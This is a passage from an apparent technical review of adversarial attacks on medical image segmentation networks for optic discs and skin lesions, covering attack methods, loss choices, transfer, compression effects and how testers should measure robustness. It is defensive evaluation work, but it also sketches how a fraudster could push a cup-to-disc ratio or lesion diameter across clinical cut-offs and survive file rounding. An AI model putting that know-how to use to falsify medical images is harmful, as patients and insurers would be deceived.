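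Nearly all of the improvement comes from the adaptive mask, which doubles the overlap and makes the perturbation smaller. The growing step size helps mainly on the disc, where it adds three points of IoU and cuts the standard deviation from 7 points to 2. On skin lesions, it reduces the L2 distance by about 6% and leaves the IoU unchanged.

An attacker who reaches an IoU of 97% has fine control over the mask. If a disc should be 120 rows tall and the network draws the right shape slightly too small, the disc will be about 118 rows tall. At 89%, a lesion meant to span 120 pixels would span about 113. That would fall short of the 6 mm cut-off in the earlier skin-lesion example, though the attacker could compensate by aiming for a larger target.

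A mask from another patient has a believable shape but may be in the wrong place. A disc outline copied from a different photograph can fall beside the real disc, and a clinician who checks the overlay would notice at once. A mask has to stay close to the true one to pass that check. Random targets therefore show how far an attacker can push the output, but they are weaker evidence about the small edits a careful fraudster would want.

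Ozbulak and colleagues also don't report how much the disc masks overlapped before the attack. Two masks from different photographs may already overlap, especially if the photographs are cropped around the disc. For example, two round discs 120 pixels across, with centres 30 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.52. If the glaucoma photographs were like that, the static version's 47% would mean that it had achieved nothing. If the disc is a small spot in a wide photograph, two random masks may not overlap, and 47% would be real progress.

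A tester can avoid this ambiguity by measuring the IoU between the target and the model's output on the unaltered image, and then calculating how much of the remaining gap the attack closes:

share of gap closed = (IoU after − IoU before) / (1 − IoU before)

Going from 0.52 to 0.97 closes 94% of the gap. The full attack on the disc is therefore impressive whatever the starting overlap was.

### The perturbation in grey levels

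Ozbulak and colleagues describe the perturbations as mostly invisible to the naked eye. On the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, the largest change (the L∞ distance times 255) is about 43 levels for the disc and 41 for the lesion.

The typical change is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of colour values, then multiplied by 255. This is a root-mean-square average, so large changes count more than small ones. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so an L2 distance of 2.47 gives a typical change of 1.4 levels. The published article doesn't state the image size. A tester who needs it can get it from the released code and trained model, which are listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and were last changed in July 2020. The table shows how much the image size affects the result.

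| | Optic disc | Skin lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 43 levels | 41 levels |
| Typical change at 256 × 256 | 1.4 levels | 2.2 levels |
| Typical change at 512 × 512 | 0.7 levels | 1.1 levels |

The largest change is much bigger than the typical one, so the perturbation must be very uneven. With an L2 distance of 2.47, at most 211 colour values in the photograph could move by the full 0.17. A shift of 43 levels in a few scattered pixels might look like noise beside a blood vessel, but it could show up as specks on smooth, pale skin.

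This unevenness also makes ASMA hard to compare with attacks that use a fixed budget, because whether its perturbations count as small depends on which distance the tester picks. A cap of 8/255 per value would rule out ASMA's largest changes, but a perturbation that changed every value by 8/255 would have an L2 distance of 13.9 on a 256 × 256 image, more than five times ASMA's figure for the disc.

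Ozbulak and colleagues also write that an L2 distance of 3.88, the skin-lesion average, modifies the images by less than 1%, but they don't explain what the percentage refers to. The numbers best fit a typical change of under 1% of the range from black to white. For colour images this holds at any size above about 224 × 224, and at 256 × 256 the typical change is 0.88%. The percentage doesn't show that fewer than 1% of the pixels change, because they give no such count and a gradient step normally alters most of the picture. The largest single change is 16% of the range.

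### What the experiment leaves open

The cup's outline may be easier to move than the disc's because its edge is blurrier, but the glaucoma network outlined only the disc, so these results can't confirm that. Ozbulak and colleagues state that ASMA also works with more than two classes, but they report no experiment on a network that outputs disc and cup together. Changing the disc alone could still matter. In the earlier glaucoma example, stretching the disc from 120 rows to 130 would lower the vertical cup-to-disc ratio from 0.70 to 0.65 if the cup's outline stayed the same.

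It is also unclear how many patients the 1,000 examples represent, or whether the networks had trained on any of the attacked photographs. The accuracy of the two U-Nets on unaltered images is described only as "comparable to the state-of-the-art". Without a figure, a reader can't rule out that these networks were unusually easy to attack.

Storage is a more practical problem. The attack works on exact decimal values between 0 and 1, but an ordinary 8-bit file holds only whole levels. If the original image used whole levels, saving the altered one erases every change smaller than half a level and rounds the rest. The typical change is 0.7 or 1.4 levels, with much of it concentrated in a few pixels, so rounding could remove a large part of the perturbation. The labels that only just flipped would be the first to revert. Ozbulak and colleagues report no test of this, so the published IoU of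 97% for unrounded images doesn't show that the attack works on saved files. Rounding wouldn't seriously hinder a determined attacker, who could round the image during the attack and continue until the rounded version worked.

ASMA also perturbs the image that enters the network, while the attackers in the earlier examples have to alter the file before software prepares it. Compression can damage the perturbation too, so researchers have tried it as a defence.

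No one tested whether people could see the difference, either. Researchers could do this simply by showing clinicians pairs of original and altered photographs, at normal size and zoomed in, asking which is which, and comparing their score with guessing. The insurer's employee in the glaucoma example needs this result because the clinic keeps the original and could compare the two.

*Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* raises a broader objection to the attacks that came before ASMA, which is that their perturbations often look like pure noise and don't represent anything that happens in medical imaging. The objection also applies to ASMA if the purpose is to predict everyday failures. It matters less for fraud, because someone who alters a file on purpose doesn't need the change to resemble one that occurs naturally.

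Ozbulak and colleagues say that ASMA gave similar results on models other than the pair they report on, and that its adversarial examples transferred to other models. They give no figures for either claim and leave the analysis and any defences to later work.

### A harder test on chest X-rays

Better evidence on both points comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) tried to make a network outline the heart as a heart symbol, a shape that does not occur in the training data. They used a smaller relative of the U-Net, trained on 100 images of 512 × 512 pixels, and tested the attack on 20 others.

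The attack was ordinary targeted PGD with 100 steps. Its loss was the negative IoU between the network's output and the target, averaged over the heart, lungs and collarbones. When each pixel could change by at most 2% of the brightness range, or about five levels out of 255, the predicted heart matched a small heart-symbol target with an IoU of 97.8% and a larger one with 95.2%. At a quarter of that limit, the IoUs fell to 88.0% and 66.7%. One-step FGSM failed, which fits the idea that an attacker has to correct side effects as they appear.

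PGD with an IoU loss reached an overlap similar to ASMA's without an adaptive mask or a growing step size, and it changed no value by more than five levels. ASMA's peak change of 43 levels is therefore more likely due to its lack of a cap than to a need for such large changes. The comparison is rough, because X-rays are grey and the networks differ. The PGD perturbation may also be larger in total, since a 2% change at every pixel adds up to an L2 distance of 10.2. Still, anyone testing a disc or lesion model should run capped PGD alongside ASMA.

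The heart symbol was no harder to force than a shapeless error. At half the cap, the network's output already matched the target symbol well at both sizes, and an untargeted attack of the same strength brought the overlap with the true organs close to zero. Bortsova and colleagues infer that the network had never really learned the shape of a real heart. If the same is true of disc and lesion networks, an attacker can force a believable outline as easily as an absurd one, and checking outputs for odd shapes won't catch an attacker who chooses a normal shape.

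They also tested the limits of the attack by scaling real outlines by factors from 0.4 to 1.8. At 0.8 and 1.2, the IoU with the target was above 95% for every organ. It stayed above 95% across the whole range for the heart, but fell to 78% for the left lung at a factor of 1.8. The attack often failed to make the network extend a lung into areas that don't look like lung, such as the dark corners of the image or the tissue above the shoulders.

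Something similar may explain why ASMA did worse on skin than on the disc. To give a small mole the outline of a large lesion, the mask has to cover a lot of plain skin. Fraud usually requires a much smaller change. For example, shortening a cup from 84 rows to 77 scales its height by 0.92, which is milder than any change in the X-ray experiment.

When the attack shrank a collarbone, the lung outline often closed around it, although the target mask labelled that area as background. The network had apparently learned that the two touch. A network trained on eyes may also have learned that the cup lies inside the disc, so a target that broke this rule might be harder to force. Attacking the heart alone also spoiled the outlines of other organs, so Bortsova and colleagues had to include the correct ones in the target. An attacker who wanted to change only the cup would probably have to specify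 the disc as well.

The perturbation can lie outside the organ whose mask it changes. Restricting it to the surrounding region that can influence the heart's pixels did not change the result, but restricting it to a tight box around the heart ruined the symbol. An investigator who compares only the disc or lesion area of two files could therefore miss part of the evidence.

### When the attacker lacks the weights

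Bortsova and colleagues repeated the attack as a transfer attack, computing each perturbation on a substitute model with the same design as the target model. The substitute shared 77 of its 100 training images with the target, and few real attackers would have such a close copy. At the 2% cap, the IoU with the small heart symbol was 36.8%, compared with 97.8% with full access.

The 36.8% IoU overstates the transfer attack's success, because the symbol and the true heart already had an IoU of about 34%. This estimate comes from the successful white-box attack, whose output matched the symbol almost perfectly and had that IoU with the true heart. The transfer attack had therefore closed only around 4% of the gap between the starting overlap and a perfect match. A perturbation at four times the cap broke up the outlines and lowered the IoU with the symbol to 28.9%.

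Bortsova and colleagues suspect that other successful white-box attacks, including ASMA, would weaken in the same way. Dong and colleagues also describe experiments on medical classifiers in which untargeted attacks transferred better than targeted ones. The measured failure deserves more weight than the contrary report from Ozbulak and colleagues, who mention transfer in a single sentence, give no figures, and don't say whether the transferred examples produced the target mask or just a worse one.

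The evidence for a forced mask applies fairly directly to the insurer's employee, who has the weights. But no measured result shown so far establishes that the dermatologist, who has only a substitute model, can reliably control the lesion's diameter. A slight enlargement may transfer better than a heart symbol, but that would need testing.

The failure may also be due to the attack method, since Bortsova and colleagues used plain PGD and note that more advanced techniques might do better. *SegTrans* (2025), one such technique for segmentation models, divides the image into rectangles and makes several versions that each keep only part of the content. It then computes the perturbation across all the versions, so the attack depends less on the quirks of the substitute model. *SegTrans* reports substantially better transfer between different segmentation models. A tester should therefore include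 a method of this kind before concluding that keeping the weights secret protects a model.

### Later targeted attacks

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) presented the closest successor to ASMA, the multi-scale attack, in *Target attack on biomedical image segmentation model based on multi-scale gradients*. They attacked U-Nets on the same two tasks, the ISIC skin lesions and the glaucoma optic disc. ASMA takes its gradient from the final scores, while the multi-scale attack also disturbs the network's internal features and combines gradients from several scales. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for labels, which grows as the network gives less probability to the target label.

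Attacking at multiple scales may help because a U-Net handles position and detail at different resolutions. The attack can move a whole region with the coarse features while adjusting its border with the fine ones. Shao and colleagues report a high IoU and pixel accuracy with the target, and smaller L2 and L∞ distances than the best earlier method. Dong and colleagues describe the multi-scale attack as an extension of ASMA.

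A second group's success on the same tasks makes it less likely that ASMA's result was a fluke of one implementation. It is weaker evidence that the attack would work in a clinic, because both groups used the same kinds of networks and data. A smaller perturbation is harder to see, but if its typical change is below half a grey level, rounding removes more of it when someone saves the file.

Progress on these two tasks has been slow since then. In 2023, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski wrote that attacks designed for particular types of eye image still had to be developed. ASMA's formulas apply unchanged to eye and skin images, so it doesn't fill that gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) still describes attacks on medical segmentation as comparatively underexplored, and notes that most earlier work on medical images concerned classifiers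 and often assumed white-box access.

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves the image unchanged and searches for altered versions of the model that would output a chosen mask, in order to measure how uncertain a prediction is. Its target masks would also suit an attack on a patient's photograph. They include masks that are entirely foreground or entirely background, masks from the training data, and versions of a reference mask that have been eroded or dilated, which moves the edge inwards or outwards.

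ASMA's random targets are masks from the training data. Eroded and dilated masks are closer to what an attacker in glaucoma screening or skin-lesion approval would want, because they keep the structure's position and nearly all of its shape. Eroding an 84-row cup by three pixels leaves 78 rows, which in a 120-row disc gives a cup-to-disc ratio of exactly 0.65. Eroding it by four pixels leaves 76 rows and a ratio of 0.63, below the referral cut-off.

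## Measuring the damage at different strengths and levels of access

ASMA forces the model to output one chosen mask and puts no cap on the perturbation. To measure how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the permitted perturbation grows, a tester needs to run an untargeted attack at a series of fixed perturbation budgets (ε) and plot accuracy against ε.

### Drawing the curve

The tester collects images with trusted reference masks and measures the model's mean Dice score on the unaltered files, which gives the point at ε = 0. The tester then attacks every image at several budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and computes the mean Dice score of the new masks against the reference masks at each budget.

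The shape of the curve can reveal a weak attack. A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows, so the model's true worst score cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured score rises, the attack has missed more damaging perturbations within its budget. For example, when Dong and colleagues attacked a fundus classifier with one-step FGSM, its accuracy was 9.2% at 4/255 and 20.4% at 8/255, although PGD reduced it to zero at 8/255. The score should also fall to about zero at some large ε. If it levels off well above zero, the model's gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack.

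A curve that passes these checks is still only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may reduce accuracy further without a larger perturbation.

A mean Dice of 0.67 could come from moderate damage to every mask or from a mixture of perfect masks and empty ones. Testers should therefore also plot the share of images that fail a threshold set in advance. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, a study of abdominal CT scans, uses such a threshold, counting an attack as successful if it lowers an organ's Dice score by 30%.

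The test should also include background pixels, which many segmentation tests leave out. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, reject this omission as unrealistic because attackers can target the background too. In a dermoscopic image, a test that ignored the background would miss a false lesion marked on healthy skin.

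### Why the choice of loss matters

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log p over all pixels, where p is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct label. The gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes 0.1, while a pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. The wrong pixel has about ten times the influence, although lowering its p further doesn't change the mask. The static version of ASMA is inefficient in much the same way.

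Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, shift the weight towards the pixels that are still correct. Their attack, SegPGD, replaces the ordinary sum with

L = (1 − λ) · Σ Lᵢ (correct pixels) + λ · Σ Lᵢ (wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last, by which time the two groups count almost equally. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can drift back to the correct label. DAG, the earlier attack on everyday photographs, has this weakness.

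Croce and colleagues propose three other losses. The masked cross-entropy loss counts only pixels that the network still labels correctly, so, as with DAG, labels can flip back and forth. A loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, avoids this abrupt cut-off because a pixel's influence fades towards zero as the network becomes more certain of the wrong label. The balanced masked loss also divides each pixel's contribution by the number of pixels in its class in the training images, so that small structures count for more.

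This balance matters for lesions and optic cups. In the earlier 10,000-pixel image, the lesion covers 800 pixels. An attack that makes the network mark every pixel as lesion flips 9,200 labels, which reduces pixel accuracy to 8% but leaves Dice at 0.15. An attack that erases the lesion from the prediction reduces Dice to zero by flipping only 800 labels. Maximising the number of wrong pixels therefore favours the first result, while minimising Dice favours the second. If the training data have the same class proportions as this image, the balanced loss gives each lesion pixel 11.5 times the weight of a background pixel.

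No single loss gives the strongest attack in every case, so Croce and colleagues run all three and keep the result that is worst for the network. They call this the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). The table shows its effect on an undefended network trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Scores are IoU averaged over the classes (mean IoU), and the network scores 77.2% without an attack. CosPGD is another segmentation attack, which gives more weight to pixels whose output still matches the correct label.

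| ε | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 48.0% | 43.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 24.0% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/255 | 8.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |

SEA gets more computing time than the other attacks, since it runs three attacks of 300 steps and the others run one. But the balanced loss alone, with 300 steps, lowers the score at 0.5/255 to 10.1%, so most of the gain comes from the choice of loss.

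These refinements may matter less when the attack targets Dice directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on six networks and four collections of CT and MRI scans, always with a Dice-based loss. Averaged over the networks, PGD and CosPGD differed by less than one Dice point on every collection. Special weighting seems to correct a weakness of cross-entropy that a Dice loss largely avoids, but this needs confirming on fundus and skin images.

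### Steps, restarts and a shrinking budget

A test with too few steps can make a model look safe and can rank two models in the wrong order. Gu and colleagues attacked street-scene segmentation networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The mean IoU of an undefended network fell from 74.0% to 1.0% within ten PGD steps. A network trained on adversarial examples still scored 28.8% after ten steps, but 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. Another hardened network scored lower after ten steps, at 24.4%, but higher after 100, at 13.0%.

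PGD often begins at a random point within the budget, so runs from different points may end in different places. A tester can restart the attack several times and keep the worst mask for each image. Croce and colleagues compared three ways to use 300 steps: one long run, three restarts of 100 steps each, and one run with a shrinking budget. For a target of 8/255, the shrinking version runs 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255, pulling the perturbation back within the new limit at each change. It gave the lowest accuracy in almost every comparison, probably because the larger budget at the start lets the attack get past points where it would otherwise stall.

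A tester can keep doubling the number of steps until the curve stops changing. Croce and colleagues found that going from 300 to 500 steps gained too little to justify the extra computation.

### A benchmark on skin lesions

Dong and colleagues provide such a curve for dermoscopic images. They trained a U-Net on ISIC 2017, a collection of 2,750 images, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, each moving every colour value by 1/255. They ran the attack separately with binary cross-entropy, an IoU-based loss and a Dice-based loss.

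They also computed the perturbations on a substitute model, SegNet, and tested them on the U-Net. SegNet is also an encoder–decoder network, but its decoder receives only the positions of the values that pooling kept, whereas a U-Net's decoder receives whole feature maps. The table gives the U-Net's mean Dice score, which is 0.883 on unaltered images.

| ε | White-box: cross-entropy | White-box: IoU loss | White-box: Dice loss | Transfer: cross-entropy | Transfer: IoU loss | Transfer: Dice loss |
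|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.663 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| 2/255 | 0.517 | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.851 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| 4/255 | 0.354 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.848 |
| 8/255 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.804 |

An attacker with full access can ruin many of the masks with a change of one grey level. A Dice of about 0.67 is close to the earlier worked example, in which the predicted lesion was the right size but missed 36% of the true one. At 8/255, the predicted and true masks barely overlap. A U-Net that outlined lungs in chest X-rays did slightly better in the same tests, with its Dice falling from 0.988 to between 0.81 and 0.84 at 1/255. This may be partly because lungs are larger than most lesions and have clearer edges.

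The choice of loss hardly matters at 1/255, where the three scores are within 0.02 of each other. At 8/255, the model's Dice score under the cross-entropy attack is nearly twice its score under the Dice attack, so testing with cross-entropy alone would overestimate the model's robustness.

For the IoU loss at 8/255, Dong and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.073 and a mean Dice of 0.193. If both averages cover the same masks, the conversion between the two scores limits the mean Dice to 0.136 at that mean IoU. Either the two scores were averaged differently or one of them is wrong. The model fails badly in either case, but it is unclear from these figures whether the IoU loss or the Dice loss makes the stronger attack.

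True worst-case performance is probably lower than any of these white-box curves. Twenty steps is few by the standards of Croce and colleagues, and the benchmark reports each loss separately instead of taking the worst mask for each image across losses. At ε = 1/255, each step is also as large as the whole perturbation budget, so the attack can't make fine adjustments.

A stronger test would take little computing time. Dong and colleagues needed about 79 seconds to run the cross-entropy attack on the skin images and 85 for the Dice attack, using one Nvidia A100 processor. If those times cover the whole test set at one budget, as seems likely, three attacks of 300 steps would take about an hour.

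### What the gap means for an outsider

At 8/255, an outsider's transfer attack from a SegNet lowers Dice by 0.06 to 0.10, and an insider's white-box attack lowers it by 0.63 to 0.74. The outsider therefore does 9% to 16% as much damage as the insider, depending on the loss. An insider who changes each colour value by one level does about twice as much damage as an outsider who changes it by eight.

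Keeping a model's weights secret therefore helps, but it doesn't make the model safe. The dermatologist in the earlier example needs a lesion 5 mm across to measure more than 6 mm. If all the error behind a Dice of 0.78 came from an outline that was evenly too large, the lesion would measure 6.25 mm. On unaltered images, where Dice is 0.883, the same assumption gives 5.6 mm. This is an extreme case, because real errors go in both directions and an untargeted attack isn't designed to favour either, but it shows that a modest fall in average Dice could still push some patients' measurements across a cut-off.

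The most effective attack depends on whether the attacker has full access to the model. Cross-entropy is the weakest of the three losses with full access, at least from 2/255 upwards, but it transfers best to other models. Malik and colleagues saw something similar on abdominal CT scans. Perturbations computed on a U-Net lowered the Dice scores of five other networks by an average of 1.3 points with PGD and 3.4 points with one-step FGSM. They suggest that an attack with many steps fits the substitute model too closely.

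Malik and colleagues also tested an attack called VAFA, which removes information from the scan's frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to the picture. Most of the damage carried over to other networks. Perturbations made on the U-Net lowered the other five networks' Dice scores by 27 to 58 points, with an average of 43, compared with 56 for the U-Net itself. VAFA transferred much better than the pixel attacks on three of the four collections, all except the scans of head and neck tumours. VAFA's limit is set differently from the pixel attacks' ε, so the comparison isn't at equal strength, but on three of the collections its altered scans were closer to the originals by a measure of visual similarity.

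The result may not carry over from CT scans to photographs of skin, but it is a good reason not to treat a Dice of 0.78 as the lowest score an outsider could cause. The SegNet figures come from plain PGD, which is a weak choice for transfer attacks.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *GenSeg*, train a separate network to produce perturbations, using the internal features of a public image model as a guide. The perturbations push each pixel's features away from their normal values and reduce the differences between classes. Once trained, this generator network needs only one pass per image and no access to the model under attack. The paper reports better transfer at 8/255 than DAG, SegPGD and CosPGD. It also tests attacks on models trained on other datasets. This is closer to the real situation than a test on two networks trained on ISIC, because a clinic's model and an outsider's substitute will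 often differ in training data as well as design. The experiments, however, use everyday photographs.

The damage from query attacks on segmentation models is harder to judge, because neither the segmentation benchmark by Dong and colleagues nor SEA includes one. On classifiers, Dong and colleagues found that a query attack did far more damage than a transfer attack. Croce and colleagues say that developing an efficient query attack for segmentation is a separate research problem. They warn that without one, SEA may overestimate the robustness of a model that resists attacks only because its gradients are unhelpful to the attacker.

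A segmentation service may give an attacker more information than a classifier does, because the returned mask shows whether a small change moved the border by even one pixel. A service that returns only the vertical cup-to-disc ratio gives one number per submission, and one that returns only "refer" or "don't refer" gives even less. A tester should run the query attack against the same output that customers receive and report the number of submissions with the score.

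### The optic disc and cup

Dong and colleagues use fundus photographs only to test classifiers, so their benchmark has no curve for the optic disc or cup. ASMA and the multi-scale attack do target the disc, but neither includes a curve for untargeted attacks at fixed budgets.

The lesion curve is a poor substitute for a disc curve because the disc is usually in a predictable place in the photograph, whereas a lesion can be anywhere and any shape. The cup has a blurrier edge than the disc, so its curve would probably fall faster, but only a test of both on the same network could confirm that.

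Anyone testing a glaucoma model should therefore draw separate curves for disc and cup, using enough photographs to estimate each curve precisely. With the 51 test images of DRISHTI-GS and a standard deviation of 0.2 in Dice score between images, the 95% margin of error on a mean is about ±0.055, nearly as large as the effect of the weakest transfer attack on skin lesions. The much larger REFUGE collection can reveal smaller differences.

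### Foundation models

Malik and colleagues included one foundation model, SAM-Med3D, which adapts Segment Anything's approach to three-dimensional medical scans. They report that it withstood transfer attacks better than the smaller networks did, and attribute this to its large-scale training.

The result may also partly reflect the lack of a good substitute, since perturbations tend to transfer worst between dissimilar models. The attackers' substitutes were networks trained from scratch on a single collection, and SAM-Med3D differs from all of them in design and training. An attacker facing a dermoscopic or fundus model built on a public foundation model would not have that problem, because they could download the same encoder, which makes up most of the network, and compute a perturbation that distorts its features. The attack by Zhang and colleagues already uses a public network's features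 in this way. Measuring how much protection the clinic's own fine-tuning gives would require a test with the public encoder as the substitute.

The transformer architecture of SAM and RETFound may make them slightly more robust to attack. Transformers compare distant parts of an image directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. On abdominal CT scans, white-box PGD lowered the Dice scores of the two transformer-based networks by 23 and 25 points and that of the U-Net by 44. On heart MRI scans, however, the transformer-based networks lost 54 and 63 points and the U-Net lost 64, so the advantage is not dependable.

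SAM-based models need a prompt, which gives the attacker a second target. If an automatic detector draws a box around the lesion, a perturbation that shifts the box may spoil the mask without affecting the segmentation network. A tester should run the attack once with the box held fixed and once through the whole system. Testing with boxes drawn around the true lesion would hide this weakness, and it also inflates the model's measured accuracy on clean images.

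### What can remove a perturbation by accident

The benchmark scores, like ASMA's, are for images that go straight into the network, not for saved files.

Rounding to 8 bits, already a problem for ASMA's smallest changes, also sets a lower limit on useful perturbation budgets. Croce and colleagues halved the mean IoU of a network for everyday photographs with a budget of 0.25/255, but an 8-bit file at the network's own resolution cannot store changes smaller than one full level. If PGD starts from the unaltered image and moves in steps of 1/255, every value it produces is a whole level, so rounding changes nothing. Dong and colleagues used steps of that size, although resizing the photographs beforehand would normally have left fractional values.

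JPEG compression removes more of a small perturbation. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 numbers, which represent patterns from overall brightness to the finest checkerboard. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for finer patterns. If a perturbation raises or lowers each brightness value in a block by one level at random, each of the 64 numbers changes by about one. In widely used software at quality 90, the step is 2 or 3 for the coarsest patterns and about 20 for the finest, so a fine-pattern number that was near zero still rounds to zero and that part of the perturbation disappears. At 8/255, or eight levels, the numbers change by about eight, which is still too little to survive rounding in the finest patterns but enough in many of the coarser ones.

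Compression should therefore weaken small perturbations much more than large ones. An attacker can respond by using only coarse patterns. VAFA works on frequency components, so it would be sensible to try it on compressed files.

Resizing has a similar averaging effect. Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 × 1,024 to 256 × 256 can replace each group of 16 pixels with its mean. If the changes within a group have random signs, the typical change shrinks to a quarter of its size. According to Gu and colleagues, Anurag Arnab and colleagues found that adversarial examples for segmentation transfer poorly across scales and other transformations.

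But resizing can also help an attacker who knows how the software does it. They can compute the perturbation at 256 × 256 and enlarge it, so that the averaging leaves it mostly intact. They can also produce changes smaller than one level at the network's input by altering only some of the 16 pixels in each group. If the software keeps one pixel from each group instead of averaging, the attacker needs to alter only that pixel. *DBA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases an attack on the reduction in resolution that takes place within networks. It reports that the attack fooled two networks on Kvasir-SEG, a collection of images of growths in the bowel, was hard to notice and transferred between models.

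Photographing a screen or a print is the harshest of these changes. It shifts, rotates and blurs the picture, alters the colours and adds glare, all of which disturb a pattern computed for exact pixel positions. A patient or doctor might copy a skin image this way with a phone, but this is less likely with fundus photographs, which normally go from the camera to the archive as files. An attacker who expects the image to be photographed can simulate many such distortions while computing the perturbation, but the resulting change is usually larger and more visible.

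To measure how much of the attack's effect survives image preparation, a tester should save each perturbed image in the clinic's format, run it through the clinic's preparation software and redraw the curve of damage against attack strength. The drop in damage shows how much protection the pipeline gives by chance. The tester should then repeat the test with an attacker who knows every step of the pipeline, because protection that depends on the attacker's ignorance may not last.

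### Noise and ordinary change as controls

An attack curve means little unless it is compared with the damage from random noise of the same size. If the noise did equal damage, the model would be fragile to perturbations in general, and an attacker would not need gradients.

Random noise normally does far less damage than an adversarial attack. In the CT and MRI tests, Malik and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the scans as a control. The noise lowered Dice scores by 0.2 to 5.6 points across the 24 combinations of network and dataset, while PGD at 8/255 lowered them by 23 to 69 points. For the U-Net on abdominal CT, the drop was 0.3 points with noise and 44 with PGD.

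The fairest control is to shuffle the adversarial perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did with DAG, because shuffling keeps its size the same. Testers of fundus or skin models can do this at every ε and plot the results as a second curve. The gap between the two curves shows how much of the damage depends on deliberately calculating the perturbation.

Smooth changes that look like something a scanner or camera might produce are a middle case between noise and a computed pixel pattern. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* trained a network to find harmful changes of this kind. A gentle change in brightness across the image lowered a U-Net's Dice score for the liver from 94.7% to 50.1%. Gently bending the anatomy lowered it to 75.1%, and both changes together lowered it to 11.2%. Uneven lighting is common in fundus photographs, so a similar test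 on them would be informative, although an attack searches for the worst lighting rather than the lighting usually found in a clinic.

Ordinary differences between clinics can do more harm than a moderate attack. On photographs from another clinic, scores for the plain U-Net of Goperma and colleagues fell by 0.39 on the disc and 0.37 on the cup. The white-box attack on skin lesions at 1/255 lowered scores by about 0.21, and the transfer attack at 8/255 lowered them by at most 0.10. These results come from different organs and datasets, so the comparison of scale is rough, but it suggests that a clinic where an insider attack is implausible should worry about a new camera before adversarial perturbations.

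For skin lesions, the Dice scores of the published U-Nets on ISIC 2018 differ by up to four points, which gives a smaller yardstick for the damage. A transfer attack lowers Dice by at most 2 points at 1/255, which is within that spread, and by 6 to 10 points at 8/255, which is clearly outside it.

Testers should measure accuracy on the unaltered images separately for each skin-tone group, because a single average can hide a group for which the model already draws poor outlines. Plotting accuracy against attack strength for each group then shows whether the perturbation widens the gap between groups or lowers accuracy about equally in every group.

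## From a wrong mask to a wrong clinical finding

A drop in Dice or IoU shows that a mask has changed, but clinicians act on a ratio or diameter measured from the mask. That measurement can stay the same when the overlap falls sharply, or change a lot when the overlap stays almost perfect.

### Overlap and clinical harm

In this example, a round optic disc 200 pixels high has a round cup 100 pixels high at its centre, giving a vertical cup-to-disc ratio of 0.50. The table shows how five wrong masks affect the overlap and the ratio.

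| Wrong mask | IoU with the true outline | Vertical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cup drawn 140 pixels across | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Cup drawn 140 pixels high but still 100 wide | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Cup with a spike at top and bottom, each 1 pixel wide and 20 long | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Disc moved 60 pixels sideways | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Disc and cup both drawn 1.4 times too large | 0.51 for each | 0.50 |

Moving the disc sideways gives the worst IoU but no error in the ratio. The two spikes add only 40 pixels to a cup of about 7,850, so the overlap score barely changes, but software that measures from the highest cup pixel to the lowest gets a height of 140. If the software first fits a smooth ellipse to the cup, the spikes would have little effect. A tester therefore has to know how the product calculates a number from a mask before deciding which masks are dangerous.

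For skin lesions too, the harm from a wrong mask depends mostly on how close the lesion's true diameter is to the cut-off. The ABCD rule treats a diameter above 6 mm as a warning sign. For two circles with the same centre, the IoU is the square of the ratio of the smaller diameter to the larger. A 5 mm lesion drawn as 7 mm crosses the cut-off with an IoU of (5/7)², or 0.51. A 10 mm lesion drawn as 14 mm has the same IoU, but it was already above 6 mm. A 5.8 mm lesion drawn as 6.1 mm crosses the cut-off with an IoU of 0.90.

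A mask can meet a minimum overlap score and still lead to a wrong clinical finding. The ISIC 2018 challenge gave no credit for a mask with an IoU below 0.65. A mask that draws a 5 mm lesion as 6.1 mm has an IoU of 0.67, so it would have earned credit while showing a warning sign that the patient doesn't have.

An attacker trying to hide a melanoma could also replace its notched outline with a smooth one of the same area. Border irregularity is often measured by the index P² / (4πA), where P is the length of the outline and A is the area inside it. The index is 1 for a circle. If the notches make the outline 30% longer than that of a circle with the same area, the index is 1.69. A round mask lowers it to 1, although most of the lesion's pixels may keep their label.

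### Cut-offs for the cup-to-disc ratio

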